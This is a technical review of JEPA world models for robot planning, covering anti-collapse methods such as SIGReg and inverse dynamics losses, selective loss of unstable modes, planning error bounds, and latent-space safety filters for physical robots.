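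Adding actions may make EMA targets less reliable. *CAPE* (2026) replaced the contrastive loss in its robot planning model with an EMA target, and the representation quickly collapsed. The paper hypothesizes that the predictor learned to ignore the action and output a nearly constant latent that matched the slow target.

*GURU* (2026), a system for automating engineering work, includes JEPAs pretrained with EMA targets and with SIGReg. The highest-scoring model used an EMA target, but training with EMA alone often collapsed, while training with SIGReg generally did not. The developers consider SIGReg more robust despite its lower score.

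### How SIGReg works

SIGReg, short for Sketched Isotropic Gaussian Regularizer, comes from *LeJEPA*, a 2025 paper by Randall Balestriero and LeCun. Testing directly whether a batch of 192-dimensional latents follows a Gaussian distribution is difficult. SIGReg replaces this with many one-dimensional tests:

1. Draw M random directions u, each a vector of length 1. LeWorldModel uses 1,024.
2. Project every latent z onto each direction, which gives one number per latent, h = u·z.
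3. For each direction, measure how far these numbers are from a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1.
4. Average the results over all directions and add the average to the training loss.

The third step uses the Epps–Pulley statistic, which compares characteristic functions. For N projected values, the empirical characteristic function is

φ_N(t) = (1/N) Σₙ exp(i·t·hₙ)

For a standard normal distribution, it is exp(−t²/2). The statistic is a weighted integral over t of the squared distance between the two functions.

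A constant latent fails this test. All its projections onto a given direction are the same number, so φ_N(t) has a magnitude of 1 for every t. At t = 2, the value for the normal distribution is 0.14, so the two differ by at least 0.86. Dimensional collapse also fails, because if the latents vary along only one of 192 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1, their projections onto a random direction typically have a standard deviation of about 0.07 rather than 1.

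The Cramér–Wold theorem states that the distributions of all one-dimensional projections of a latent z determine its full distribution. The characteristic function of z at a vector v is E[exp(i·v·z)]. If v = tu, where t is its length and u its direction, this equals the characteristic function of the projection u·z at t. The projections therefore determine the full characteristic function, which determines the distribution. If every projection is standard normal, the latents must follow an isotropic Gaussian.

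This guarantee requires all directions and unlimited data. LeWorldModel applies SIGReg separately to each time step, with 1,024 directions and 128 latents, so the match is approximate.

SIGReg is stricter than the VICReg penalties. Suppose a latent represents an angle θ as (√2 cos θ, √2 sin θ), with all angles equally likely. Both dimensions have a variance of 1 and their covariance is zero, so VICReg imposes no penalty. SIGReg does, because points on a circle do not have Gaussian projections. SIGReg's strictness rules out more kinds of collapse, but it also penalises a good representation of an angle.

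SIGReg is easier to tune than VICReg. Terver, Balestriero and colleagues compared the two methods on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. Their best accuracies were similar, at 91.0% for SIGReg and 90.1% for VICReg, but SIGReg had a higher average across settings, at 89.2% against 84.9%. SIGReg still needs a suitable weight. In one comparison, its accuracy ranged from 90.9% with a weight of 10 to 27.2% with a weight of 0.1.

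### LeWorldModel

LeWorldModel, released in March 2026, combines next-latent prediction with SIGReg:

L = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ·SIGReg(Z), with λ = 0.1

Here Z is the batch of latents. The model has no stop-gradient or target network, so gradients from both terms reach the encoder.

The encoder, a small vision transformer with about 5 million parameters, turns each image into 192 numbers. A projection with batch normalisation follows it, because the transformer's own layer normalisation interferes with SIGReg. The predictor is a six-layer transformer with about 10 million parameters. The action adjusts the normalisation in each layer, and this adjustment starts at zero so that actions gain influence gradually. Training takes a few hours on one GPU.

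Each model step covers five environment steps. The planner searches five model steps ahead and keeps the best 30 of 300 candidate action sequences in each round. It runs up to 30 rounds on PushT. The agent then executes all 25 environment steps of the chosen plan before planning again.

Maes and colleagues tested LeWorldModel on PushT, Reacher, Cube and TwoRoom. Each goal came from 25 steps later in a recorded trajectory, and the agent had 50 steps to reach it. On PushT, LeWorldModel succeeded in 96.0% of episodes, DINO-WM in 92.0% and PLDM in 78.0%, averaged over three seeds. The lead over DINO-WM is two of the 50 test episodes, so it is less secure than the lead over PLDM. LeWorldModel also did best on Reacher, but DINO-WM did slightly better on Cube, and both DINO-WM and PLDM did better on TwoRoom.

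TwoRoom is the simplest of the four tasks. Maes and colleagues suggest that its two-dimensional positions are hard to spread into a 192-dimensional Gaussian, which may distort the latent space. Probes recovered the agent's position about as well from LeWorldModel as from PLDM, so missing information does not explain the gap. How the planner scores plans may contribute to such failures. In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, Vesessook and Yang studied similar models in a setup where the agent executes only part of each plan before replanning. Scoring the state at the end of the executed part, instead of at the end of the whole plan, repaired planning on both TwoRoom and PushT.

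The ablations on PushT show which choices matter:

| Change | PushT success |
|---|---|
| Full model | 96.0% |
| ResNet-18 encoder instead of a transformer | 94.0% |
| Added image reconstruction loss | 86.0% |
| Larger predictor | 86.7% |
| Smaller predictor | 80.7% |
| No dropout in the predictor | 78.0% |
| Dropout of 50% instead of 10% | 66.7% |

LeWorldModel's success rate stayed above 80% for values of λ from 0.01 to 0.2 and fell sharply at 0.5. The number of random directions had little effect, but performance was worse when the latents had fewer than about 184 dimensions. The predictor's size and dropout also had large effects, and without dropout LeWorldModel did no better than PLDM. Maes and colleagues describe λ as the only hyperparameter that needs tuning, which is true only of the loss.

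The model's prediction error rose significantly when an object teleported but not when one changed colour, which suggests that the latent represents position more strongly than colour. Zhu and colleagues found a more serious omission, in which LeWorldModel ignored the ball the agent controlled.

### Anti-collapse losses based on actions

Recorded actions offer another way to prevent collapse. *Sensorimotor World Models* showed that an inverse dynamics loss could replace SIGReg entirely. This loss also penalises the slow-feature solution, because a latent that never changes within an episode carries no information about individual actions.

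*Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* used an inverse dynamics loss to repair an encoder that had discarded information about both the pusher and the objects. Control experiments indicated that the improvement came from the loss's gradient into the encoder. In larger encoders, the same loss made the lost variables recoverable but did not yet restore planning.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-JEPA*, changed what the action decoder receives. An ordinary inverse dynamics network takes both latents, zₜ and zₜ₊₁. It may be able to guess the action from cues in one of them without using what changed. Delta-JEPA's decoder receives only the difference:

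L = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ‖D(zₜ₊₁ − zₜ) − aₜ‖², with λ = 10

If successive latents are always identical, their difference is always zero, and the decoder D can only return the same action every time. The full model uses the difference between latents five steps apart to decode all five actions between them. With λ = 0, the model nearly collapsed and almost never reached the goal on PushT. Decoding from the difference instead of from both latents raised PushT success from 76.5% to 89.1%, but changed the results on Reacher and Cube by about one point or less.

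Boylan and Hokamp kept both latents as input but replaced regression with a contrastive choice among the actions in the batch. Their model is called AC-MTM. For N transitions, a collapsed encoder gives the same input every time, so the network must assign the same probabilities p₁, …, p_N to the candidate actions throughout. Each action is the right answer once, so the average loss is

−(1/N) Σᵢ ln pᵢ ≥ ln N

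The bound holds because probabilities that sum to 1 have their largest product when they are all equal. With LeWorldModel's batches of 128 four-frame sequences, N is 384 and a collapsed encoder's loss cannot fall below 5.95. Under ordinary regression, a collapsed encoder can predict the average action, so its loss is only the variance of the actions.

This difference may explain results on Reacher. With regression, two of Boylan and Hokamp's three training runs collapsed, succeeding in only 11.5% and 13.5% of episodes, while all three AC-MTM runs reached at least 64%. But regression reached 80.3% in the version of Delta-JEPA that decoded actions from both latents, so the weight of the loss or other training details must also matter.

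The table combines planning results from the two papers, in percent. Sub-JEPA is a variant of LeWorldModel that applies the Gaussian penalty within subspaces of the latent.

| Tested by | Model | TwoRoom | Reacher | PushT | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | PLDM | 93.7 | 64.3 | 76.1 | 57.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues | LeWorldModel | 74.9 | 79.9 | 84.5 | 64.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Sub-JEPA | 90.6 | 81.0 | 63.7 | 62.7 |
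| Zhang and colleagues | Delta-JEPA | 100.0 | 81.3 | 89.1 | 79.3 |
| Boylan and Hokamp | LeWorldModel | 85.5 | 68.8 | 93.2 | 66.2 |
| Boylan and Hokamp | AC-MTM | 90.7 | 68.3 | 86.7 | 78.8 |

Both papers found that action-based losses helped on TwoRoom and Cube. Their results on PushT conflict. Delta-JEPA beat LeWorldModel there, but its 89.1% is below the 93.2% that LeWorldModel reached in the other paper. LeWorldModel's results differ between the two papers by about 9 to 11 points on three of the four tasks, as much as many of the gaps between methods. One likely reason is training length, since Zhang and colleagues trained for 50 epochs and Boylan and Hokamp for ten.

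The gap was largest on a harder task, in which a robot arm operates a drawer, a window, buttons and a cube. AC-MTM succeeded in 80% of episodes and LeWorldModel in 58%, although LeWorldModel's latents had not collapsed. Random actions succeeded in 52% of episodes in a single test, so LeWorldModel barely improved on chance. Neither model solved the tasks under the benchmark's official rules, which allow 750 steps to reach fixed goals.

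Action-based losses, like the inverse-dynamics features used for curiosity, may omit things the actions barely affect. In the 2022 moving-dot study, inverse dynamics located the agent's dot regardless of background noise but failed to capture useful information about other dots. In PushT, the pusher affects the block only on contact. A linear probe for the block's orientation had an R² of 0.51 with AC-MTM and 0.79 with LeWorldModel. Boylan and Hokamp consider this a plausible reason for AC-MTM's lower success on PushT.

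Some systems therefore combine remedies. *H-JEPA* (2026), which plans at several levels of detail, uses both inverse dynamics and SIGReg. Yan and colleagues kept SIGReg but trained the latent to predict the robot's own sensor readings and changes in its joint angles. They argue that actions are an ambiguous target because several action sequences can produce the same movement. Adding ordinary inverse dynamics to LeWorldModel left the gripper's rotation almost unreadable, with a correlation of at most 0.11. Training on the sensor readings raised the correlation to 0.98 with a nonlinear probe. This method requires a robot that records its own state, and the readings describe the robot rather than the objects around it.

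## What a well-spread latent space can still lose

SIGReg and similar penalties largely prevent complete collapse, so in 2026 several groups studied selective collapse, in which a latent space loses particular information while its overall spread looks healthy. They found that the latent space can omit motions that grow unless a controller corrects them, or fail to distinguish the effects of different actions.

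The moving-dot experiments had already shown one such failure, in which the latent copies a background that stays fixed within each episode. *H-JEPA* proves that no penalty based only on the distribution of single latents can exclude this solution if the background varies continuously between episodes. Excluding it requires a loss that compares latents at different times. In the paper's measurements, most of the latent variance in environments with diverse scenes came from differences between episodes, and little came from the movements of the robot arm.

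### Unstable modes

A linear system has modes, which are patterns of motion that it multiplies by a fixed factor at each step. A mode dies out by itself if its factor has a magnitude below 1. An unstable mode, such as the fall of a balanced pole, has a factor with a magnitude above 1.

Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, asked when a controller that receives only latents can bring a linear system back to rest. If the observations reveal the full state and the actions can stabilise the system, the controller can succeed if and only if the latents reveal every mode whose factor has magnitude 1 or more. Because the controller can use the whole history of latents, a latent that is a single number mixing several modes can be enough. The paper also proves that prediction loss and SIGReg can both be at their minimum when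 the encoder drops every mode the controller needs.

For example, take a system with two coordinates and one action:

u′ = 1.2u + a and v′ = 0.5v + a

If the actions are Gaussian with variance 0.75 and v starts with variance 1, the variance of v stays at 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. When the encoder outputs z = v, the predictor 0.5z + a is exact and the latents follow a standard Gaussian at every step. With unlimited data, the prediction loss and the SIGReg penalty are both zero, although the latent contains no information about the current value of u.

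If the system is started twice with the same v but slightly different values of u, the latents are identical, so a deterministic controller takes the same action in both runs. The latents then stay identical, and so do the actions. The difference in u grows by a factor of 1.2 per step, or 38-fold in 20 steps, so no controller that reads only these latents can bring the system to rest in both runs.

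The proof shows that such minimisers exist, but it doesn't show that training always finds them. In this example, a latent equal to u would also be exactly predictable. Its variance would grow at every step, though, so SIGReg would favour v. If a controller had held u steady while the data was collected, both latents could reach zero loss.

Realistic data may make the problem worse. Toso and colleagues simulated a system with an unstable mode (factor 1.25) and a stable mode (factor 0.85), and used a one-dimensional latent. They gave the starting states a standard deviation of 0.01 along the unstable mode and 0.3 along the stable one, because a policy that avoids failure rarely visits the large deviations that would reveal an unstable mode. The model trained with SIGReg learned the wrong direction, and its controller failed.

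### Recovering actions from the first and last latents

Their remedy is endpoint inverse dynamics, which trains a network to recover all H actions in a sequence from the latents at its start and end. For linear systems with sufficiently varied actions, Toso and colleagues prove that an encoder with zero loss keeps every direction that the actions can reach within H steps. If the encoder dropped such a direction, two action sequences could lead to the same final latent, and the network could not recover which one was taken.

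The guarantee is limited because exactly recovering H actions, each with m variables, requires at least mH latent dimensions. In the two-coordinate example, the latent z = v recovers a single action exactly, since a = z′ − 0.5z, so a one-step loss reaches zero even though the latent omits u. With H = 2 the guarantee covers u, but recovering both actions requires a two-dimensional latent, which doesn't compress the state. The same trade-off arises in any linear system where one action variable can steer every mode.

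In practice, Toso and colleagues do not require the loss to reach zero. Their second theorem shows that, over long sequences, the effects of actions concentrate in the unstable directions. In the example, an action's effect after four further steps is 2.07 on u and 0.06 on v. This may make u easier to learn, but it does not guarantee that the latent will encode it. Without noise, the actions can be recovered equally accurately from a latent equal to u or one equal to v, because each supplies one equation.

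The loss nevertheless worked in both of their linear test systems, where the encoder kept the unstable direction. They then trained 192-dimensional latents on CartPole, in which a moving cart balances a pole. The table shows how often three kinds of controller kept the pole up in ten trials.

| Training losses | Linear controller | Cross-entropy method | Gradient-based planner |
|---|---|---|---|
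| One-step prediction, SIGReg | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| Multi-step prediction, SIGReg | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| One-step prediction, endpoint inverse dynamics | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The linear controller relies on a linear approximation of the predictor around the upright position, and its failure shows that this approximation was poor. But the two planners succeeded with the same SIGReg models, so those latents must have contained enough information to balance the pole. The encoder also received the cart's position, the pole's angle and both speeds directly. CartPole is therefore not a clear case of the collapse described in the theory.

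On Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot, the planner also failed with SIGReg. It moved the robot at 0.08 m/s after one-step training and 0.46 m/s after multi-step training. With endpoint inverse dynamics, the speed was 2.91 m/s, compared with 3.61 m/s when the planner used the simulator itself. All the models came from a single training seed.

The loss cannot restore what a frozen encoder has discarded or distorted. Toso and colleagues trained small networks on top of two frozen image encoders for CartPole. With iBOT and multi-step prediction, adding endpoint inverse dynamics raised the linear controller's success from 0% to 100%. No version produced a working linear controller with DINOv2. Near the upright position, DINOv2's latents moved 22 to 26 times as far as the physical state, while iBOT's moved about equally far.

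### Reconstructing states along a predicted path

An alternative remedy is to train a decoder on predicted latents. Lutkus, Lindemann and Tu (2026), in *Learning Stabilizing Latent Feedback Controllers via Multi-Step Backward Losses*, encode only the first state, apply the predictor for T steps, and penalise the error in reconstructing the true state at every step. They call this a backward loss because it maps latents back to states, whereas a forward loss compares predicted latents with encoded ones.

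A backward loss over many steps heavily penalises omitting unstable modes. Suppose u and v both start with variance 1, there are no actions, and the latent has one dimension. Over steps 0 to 20, omitting u adds an average squared error of about 229, while omitting v adds about 0.06. For linear systems, Lutkus and colleagues prove that the encoder's error in capturing the non-decaying modes shrinks towards zero as T grows. With a suitable design method, the resulting controller stabilises the real system.

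They also prove that a forward loss with an anti-collapse penalty can reach its minimum with a latent that omits an unstable mode, however long the horizon and even if the latent has more dimensions than there are unstable modes. A single-step backward loss is not enough either, because when one mode strongly drives another, every controller that stabilises the learned model may fail on the real system.

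Lutkus and colleagues tested the losses on a simulated flexible arm with 20 sections, 40 state variables and one unstable mode. When they trained neural networks on the full nonlinear arm, the backward loss led to a controller that returned the arm to upright from a heavily bent position. With the forward loss and SIGReg, the arm hit the ground within 0.46 seconds.

Their experiments with linear models had more mixed results. The table shows how many of eight training runs led to a stabilising controller when the latent had four dimensions.

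| Loss and penalty | T = 1 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 20 | T = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward, SIGReg on trajectory states | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 8 |
| Forward, SIGReg on trajectory states | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Forward, SIGReg on artificial Gaussian states | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The setup in the second row is closest to how LeWorldModel applies SIGReg, and it usually found the unstable mode, at shorter horizons than the backward loss needed. This is consistent with the theorem, which shows only that some minimisers miss the mode. One possible explanation is that SIGReg disfavours directions whose variance changes quickly along a trajectory. The arm has exactly four modes that change slowly, including the unstable one, and the others lose over 90% of their variance in one step. The forward results use the penalty weight that gave the most successes, and only four of five runs succeeded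 with 1,000 recorded trajectories.

The theory of backward losses assumes access to the full state. A world model trained on images would have to reconstruct future images instead, and could again fail to represent small objects.

### Differences between actions

*AVL-JEPA* describes a related failure, which it calls causal dynamics information collapse, where the model predicts nearly the same change in the latent for two actions with different physical effects. Penalties on spread don't detect this either, because they don't depend on which action led to which latent.

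The paper tested LeWorldModel on 100 simulator states with the same 12 action sequences in each. It compared how much the predicted latent changes differed from each other with how much the physical results differed. On TwoRoom, the rank correlation between these differences was 0.35.

AVL adds two training stages to LeWorldModel while keeping SIGReg:

1. A network predicts the executed actions from the current latent and the change in the latent. It subtracts its internal response to a change of zero, so the current state cannot give away the action by itself.
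2. Training adds noise to some of the current images, while the target remains the latent of the clean future image. The encoder could make noisy and clean images agree by discarding information, but the action loss penalises this if the information concerns the action.

The correlation on TwoRoom rose to 0.53. The table shows planning success in percent, over ten seeds with 50 episodes each.

| Task | LeWorldModel | First stage only | AVL |
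|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 88.4 | 92.8 | 93.2 |
| PushT | 96.0 | 95.5 | 96.0 |
| Reacher | 86.4 | 82.4 | 85.2 |
| Cube | 73.2 | 69.1 | 78.2 |

With clean images, AVL helped on two tasks and made little difference on the others. The action loss alone lowered success on Reacher and Cube, so better information about actions cannot fully explain the improvement.

AVL's largest gains came when the experimenters disturbed the camera image. With strong noise, AVL's success rate on PushT was 81.5%, compared with 15.3% for LeWorldModel. Part of this gain probably comes from training on noisy images. But AVL also raised success from 14.0% to 62.0% on images with more saturated colours, which it had not seen in training. LeWorldModel's 96.0% success rate on clean images suggests that its latents already contained what PushT requires, but that small changes in the image disrupted its predictions.

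### Irreversible steps and directed distances

A planner that compares latents by ordinary distance has another limitation. Pushing a cup along a table and tipping it over may move the latent equally far, but the agent can undo only the push. *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* replaces the ordinary distance with a directed one:

d(x → y) = Σᵢ max(0, yᵢ − xᵢ)

Only coordinates that increase add to the distance. If an upright cup has the latent (0, 3) and a tipped cup has (0, 0), the distance from upright to tipped is 0, and the distance back is 3.

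The method, Sense, trains its encoder with a single contrastive loss. For each observation in a batch of B, the model predicts which of B candidates came later in the same trajectory, giving higher probability to candidates whose encodings are nearer. As in AC-MTM, a constant encoder makes all candidates equally likely, so its loss is ln B, or 5.55 for batches of 256. Any encoder that places later states closer than average can be scaled down to give a loss slightly below ln B, so a constant encoder is not a local minimum. The predictor is trained afterwards, with the encoder frozen.

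An irreversible step never occurs in reverse in the data, so the loss shortens the distance from the state before the step to the state after it and lengthens the distance back. Sense uses this return distance as a measure of danger, without any labels for irreversible events.

The paper tests this measure with the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen irreversible step gets a higher danger score than a randomly chosen reversible one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The other methods have only a symmetric distance, so their danger score is the length of the step.

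| Environment | Irreversible event | EMA target | VICReg | LeWorldModel | Sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | the cup tips over | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Cliff | the agent falls off an edge | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Sokoban | a box gets stuck at a wall or in a corner | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Pendulum | the pole falls | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.95 |

LeWorldModel scored close to chance despite its high effective rank, while Sense did much better with a far lower rank. The low scores show that distances in LeWorldModel's latent space do not indicate danger, but the latents may still contain the information, since a probe might have distinguished a tipped cup from an upright one.

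For goals three steps away, LeWorldModel's planner succeeded in at least 96% of trials in all four environments. For goals 40 steps away, the three baselines failed in 38% to 52% of Cup trials and 41% to 76% of Cliff trials, mostly through irreversible events, while Sense failed in 0% of Cup trials and 1% of Cliff trials. Replacing the learned predictor with the true physics barely changed the failure rates of LeWorldModel and VICReg, so the failures came from their distances rather than their predictions.

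Training with the same loss but a symmetric distance lowered the AUC to between 0.79 and 0.86 in three environments and to 0.43 in Pendulum. In Cup, 33% of trials with distant goals ended in an irreversible event with the symmetric distance, compared with none for Sense. A directional distance did not help the planner in Pendulum, where about a fifth of trials ended in a fall with either distance.

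The evidence comes from one author and small environments, mostly with 32 × 32 images, five actions and data from random play. Sense also depends on what the data contains. If nobody closes a door in the recorded trajectories, opening it will look irreversible.

### Prediction error and planning error

Good predictions do not guarantee good plans, even when the latent contains everything the task needs. In *LeMario*, Bai (2026) trained a version of LeWorldModel on 737,134 frames of Super Mario Bros. The model predicted five steps ahead better than strong baselines, and its planner reached nearby goals. But Mario could not reliably jump over the first major obstacle or reach a distant goal.

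A theorem from You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, helps explain such gaps. Let D(p) be the distance between the goal latent and the latent that plan p would really lead to, and let D̂(p) be the distance the model predicts. If the planner chooses p̂ and the best candidate is p*, then

D(p̂) − D(p*) ≤ 2 max |D̂(p) − D(p)|

where the maximum covers all candidate plans. The model may overrate the chosen plan and underrate the best one, which gives the factor of 2.

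The bound depends on the largest error, whereas training reduces an average. Suppose a planner compares 300 plans, and the model predicts the cost of 299 of them exactly. The lowest of those costs is 1. The last plan has a true cost of 10, but the model predicts 0. The average error is only 0.03, but the planner picks this plan, whose cost is 9 higher than the best plan's. A search for low predicted costs tends to find plans whose costs the model underestimates. These plans are also likely to involve states unlike those in the training data, where the prediction loss is a poor measure of the model's accuracy.

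In experiments by You and colleagues, three models trained on PushT had prediction losses on held-out data within 8% of their average, but succeeded in 78%, 84% and 92% of episodes. Across all runs on PushT and TwoRoom, the rank correlation between prediction loss and success was 0.024. A score that measured prediction accuracy on the states that the planner's candidate actions reach had a rank correlation with success of 0.62. However, the experiments used only three seeds per setting, and choosing between models by this score worked no better than choosing by success. Min and colleagues are less pessimistic about prediction error, which they found informative in aggregate in models that had not collapsed, but not about which action to select.

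The theorem does not protect against selective collapse, because D and D̂ are both distances between latents. In the two-coordinate example, the encoder that drops u predicts every latent exactly. The bound is then zero, and the planner finds the best plan by its own measure, even though u grows without limit.

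## Safety checks computed in a latent space

A planner that works from a defective latent could still be safe if something else blocked its dangerous actions. A latent safety filter is designed to block such actions, whether they come from a planner, a trained policy or a human operator. But the filter also computes its decisions from a latent, often the planner's own, so it may be missing the same information as the planner.

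### How a latent safety filter works

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built filters for failures that are easy to see but hard to define with a formula, such as spilling the contents of a bag. The method has four steps:

1. Train a world model on recorded observations and actions, including some that end in failure.
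2. Label observations as safe or failed, and train a classifier ℓ(z) that is positive for safe latents and negative for failed ones.
3. Learn a value V(z) that is negative when failure has become unavoidable, along with a fallback policy that chooses the safest action.
4. While the robot is running, predict the latent z′ that the proposed action would lead to. Execute the action if V(z′) is above a small threshold, and otherwise use the fallback policy.

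The third step adapts Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory. In a deterministic model, the value satisfies

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′)}

V is the lowest value of ℓ along the best available path, whereas an ordinary value function adds up rewards. Suppose ℓ is 1 while a bag is upright or tipping and −1 once it has spilled. If every action from a tipping bag leads to a spill, V is already −1 while the bag is tipping, so the filter blocks any action that would start it tipping. In practice, reinforcement learning approximates a discounted version of V using sequences generated by the world model.

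In one simulated task, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. During an unsafe sequence, V was already negative at step 14, as the blocks began to tip, but the classifier detected failure only at step 28, when they had fallen. The filter reduced failures from 36% to 20% of 50 trials. When a real arm lifted an open bag of Skittles, the filter reduced the number of trials with a spill from 11 to 4 out of 15.

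The filter can protect only against outcomes that its world model can predict. It failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which were stiffer than the Skittles bags in the training data. The method has no formal guarantee, because the world model, the classifier and the value function can all contain errors.

Later versions changed how the filter intervenes and who defines failure. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) replaced the abrupt switch to a fallback policy with the smallest correction that keeps the value high enough. This raised safe completion of the bag task from 38% to 80%. They assume that one can tell from an observation whether a failure has occurred. In *AnySafe*, Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025) let the user specify a failure with an image. Similarity between raw latents often did not reflect similarity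 between failures, so they trained another network on top of the latent to improve the similarity measure.

### States that share a latent

The fiber of a latent is the set of true states that the encoder maps to it. A filter's decision depends only on the latent and the proposed action, so it is the same for every state on a fiber. If the action is safe from one state on the fiber and dangerous from another, the decision is wrong for at least one of them. This holds for a classifier, a reachability value, the return distance in Sense and any other function of the latent and action. A larger network or more training data for the filter cannot prevent such errors while the encoder stays the same.

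Complete collapse maps all states to the same latent representation, so the filter must either block an action in every state or allow it in every state. Under selective collapse, safe and dangerous states share only some latent representations, so a filter may do well in most tests.

Two states can share a latent because they produce the same observation or because the encoder discards the difference between their observations. A better encoder can separate them only in the second case.

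### Hazards the camera does not show

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) studies information that is missing from the observations themselves. It distinguishes an estimation gap, where the observations don't reveal whether a failure is happening, from a prediction gap, where they reveal a failure only once it has happened.

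One experiment tested an estimation gap using a robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hotplate. The safety filter had to lift the pan before the wax exceeded 72 °C. It failed in 17 of 20 trials with colour images alone, but succeeded in all 20 with both colour and infrared images.

Kim and colleagues used a linear probe to estimate how much each type of image reduced uncertainty about the safety label. The estimated reduction was 22% for colour images and 80% for infrared. The probe's raw accuracy of 87% on colour images would have been misleading, because its accuracy averaged over the safe and unsafe classes was only 63%.

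To fix this, they trained the world model to reconstruct infrared images from colour ones, so that the robot needed only a colour camera after training. The new filter made the robot lift the pan in all 20 trials. The encoder did not gain information about the current label, but the world model became better at predicting that lifting the pan would help. The filter still could not accurately detect when the wax was about to overheat, so it intervened earlier and at more variable temperatures than the filter with infrared input.

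One experiment tested a prediction gap by having a robot arm tilt an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. Colour images show a spill but not whether the bottle contains anything. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the action sequences that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor made this mistake only once.

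The remedy was conformal calibration, which chooses the filter's threshold using n unsafe cases held out from training. The filter computes a danger score for each case. If a new unsafe case comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores. Setting the threshold at the k-th lowest calibration score therefore lets through an unsafe case with probability at most k/(n + 1). With 598 cases and a target of 2%, k is 11, because 11/599 is 1.8% and 12/599 is slightly more than 2%.

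The bound holds even if the danger score is poor, but a poor score makes the filter block more safe actions. Kim and colleagues set a target of 12%, and after calibration the colour-only filter and the filter with touch each allowed 7 of 50 pours from a full bottle. When the bottle was empty, and pouring was therefore safe, the filter with touch allowed 60% of pours and the colour-only filter allowed 18%.

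### A failure that no latent monitor can detect

In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) constructed a system in which the encoder drops information and no check on the latent can reveal the resulting failure. The state has two coordinates that change at the rates

ẋ₁ = u and ẋ₂ = bx₁ − ax₂

where u is the control input and a is negative, which makes x₂ unstable. The encoder keeps only x₁, so z = x₁, and the latent model ż = u is exact. The system is safe as long as h = 1 − x₁ − 0.5x₂ is not negative.

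Suppose a = −1, u = 0 and x₁ starts at 0. If x₂ also starts at 0, nothing changes and h stays at 1. If x₂ starts at 0.1, it grows as 0.1eᵗ, and h = 1 − 0.05eᵗ becomes negative after about three units of time and then falls without limit. A barrier function is a safety score that a filter keeps from becoming negative. The latent z is 0 throughout both runs, so the latent barrier function 1 − z stays at 1.

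Both runs produce identical histories of latents and inputs, so a monitor computed from those histories has the same output in both and cannot detect the failure. This holds even for monitors with unlimited memory and for tests based on the latent model's prediction error, which is exactly zero. A monitor could detect the failure only by using something other than the encoder's output.

The proof that no latent safety certificate exists also assumes that the true safety value h falls without limit as the hidden coordinate x₂ grows. If 0.5x₂ were replaced by 0.5·tanh(x₂), the hidden coordinate could lower h by at most 0.5. A filter could then stay safe by assuming this worst case and keeping z at or below 0.5, but it would be overcautious because it would also reject some safe states.

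A similar failure can occur when a moving cart balances a pole. For a given force on the cart, the motion of a frictionless pole does not depend on the cart's position or speed. A model can therefore predict the pole's motion exactly from an encoder that keeps only the pole's angle and rate of rotation. Mootz and colleagues simulated two runs with identical latents in which the carts ran off opposite ends of the track, one after 9.0 seconds and the other after 1.8 seconds.

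### When a latent guarantee carries over

A latent barrier function can still guarantee something about the real system if safety varies by a limited amount within each fiber. To measure this variation, Mootz and colleagues choose a reference state on each fiber. The fiber defect is the largest amount by which the safety of any reachable state on that fiber falls below the reference state's safety. Their transfer bound is

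h ≥ −(Le/α + D)

where D is the largest fiber defect and e is the largest error in the latent model's prediction of how fast the latent moves. L limits how much the barrier function φ changes per unit of latent distance. According to the latent model, the filter never lets φ fall faster than αφ.

The first margin, Le/α, covers model error, which can make φ fall at most Le faster than predicted. The rate of change of φ is therefore at least −αφ − Le. This bound is zero when φ reaches −Le/α, so φ cannot fall below that level. The second margin, D, covers variation within the fiber. The actual state can be less safe than the reference state by at most D, and the designer must ensure that φ does not exceed the reference state's true safety.

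The lower bound on h is negative, so it does not establish safety by itself. To guarantee that h stays above zero, the filter must keep φ above a positive margin, which may not be possible everywhere.

In the two-coordinate system, suppose the latent stays at 0.5, b is 1 and x₂ starts between −0.5 and 0.8. The barrier function is always 0.5, whatever the value of a:

| a | Latent barrier | Fiber defect | Worst true safety |
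|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| 0 or less | 0.5 | infinite | no lower limit |

For linear systems, Mootz and colleagues proved that the margin is finite if true safety does not depend on any mode that is both unstable and hidden from the latent. If it does, no continuous barrier function works. Both results require further conditions, such as limits on the visible part of the state. The requirement on hidden modes is weaker than the one Toso and colleagues found for control, since an unstable mode can stay hidden if it doesn't affect safety.

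They also trained 60 small encoders for the cart and pole, half of them with an added loss for recovering the cart's position. This loss reduced the median estimated fiber defect from 0.803 to 0.032, but the latent model's error was slightly higher on average. The estimated margins would allow a guarantee for 29 of the 30 encoders with the added loss and for none of the others. These estimates come from samples, so they do not certify safety. The cart stayed on the track with all but one of the 60 encoders, so an unusable bound did not mean that control had failed.

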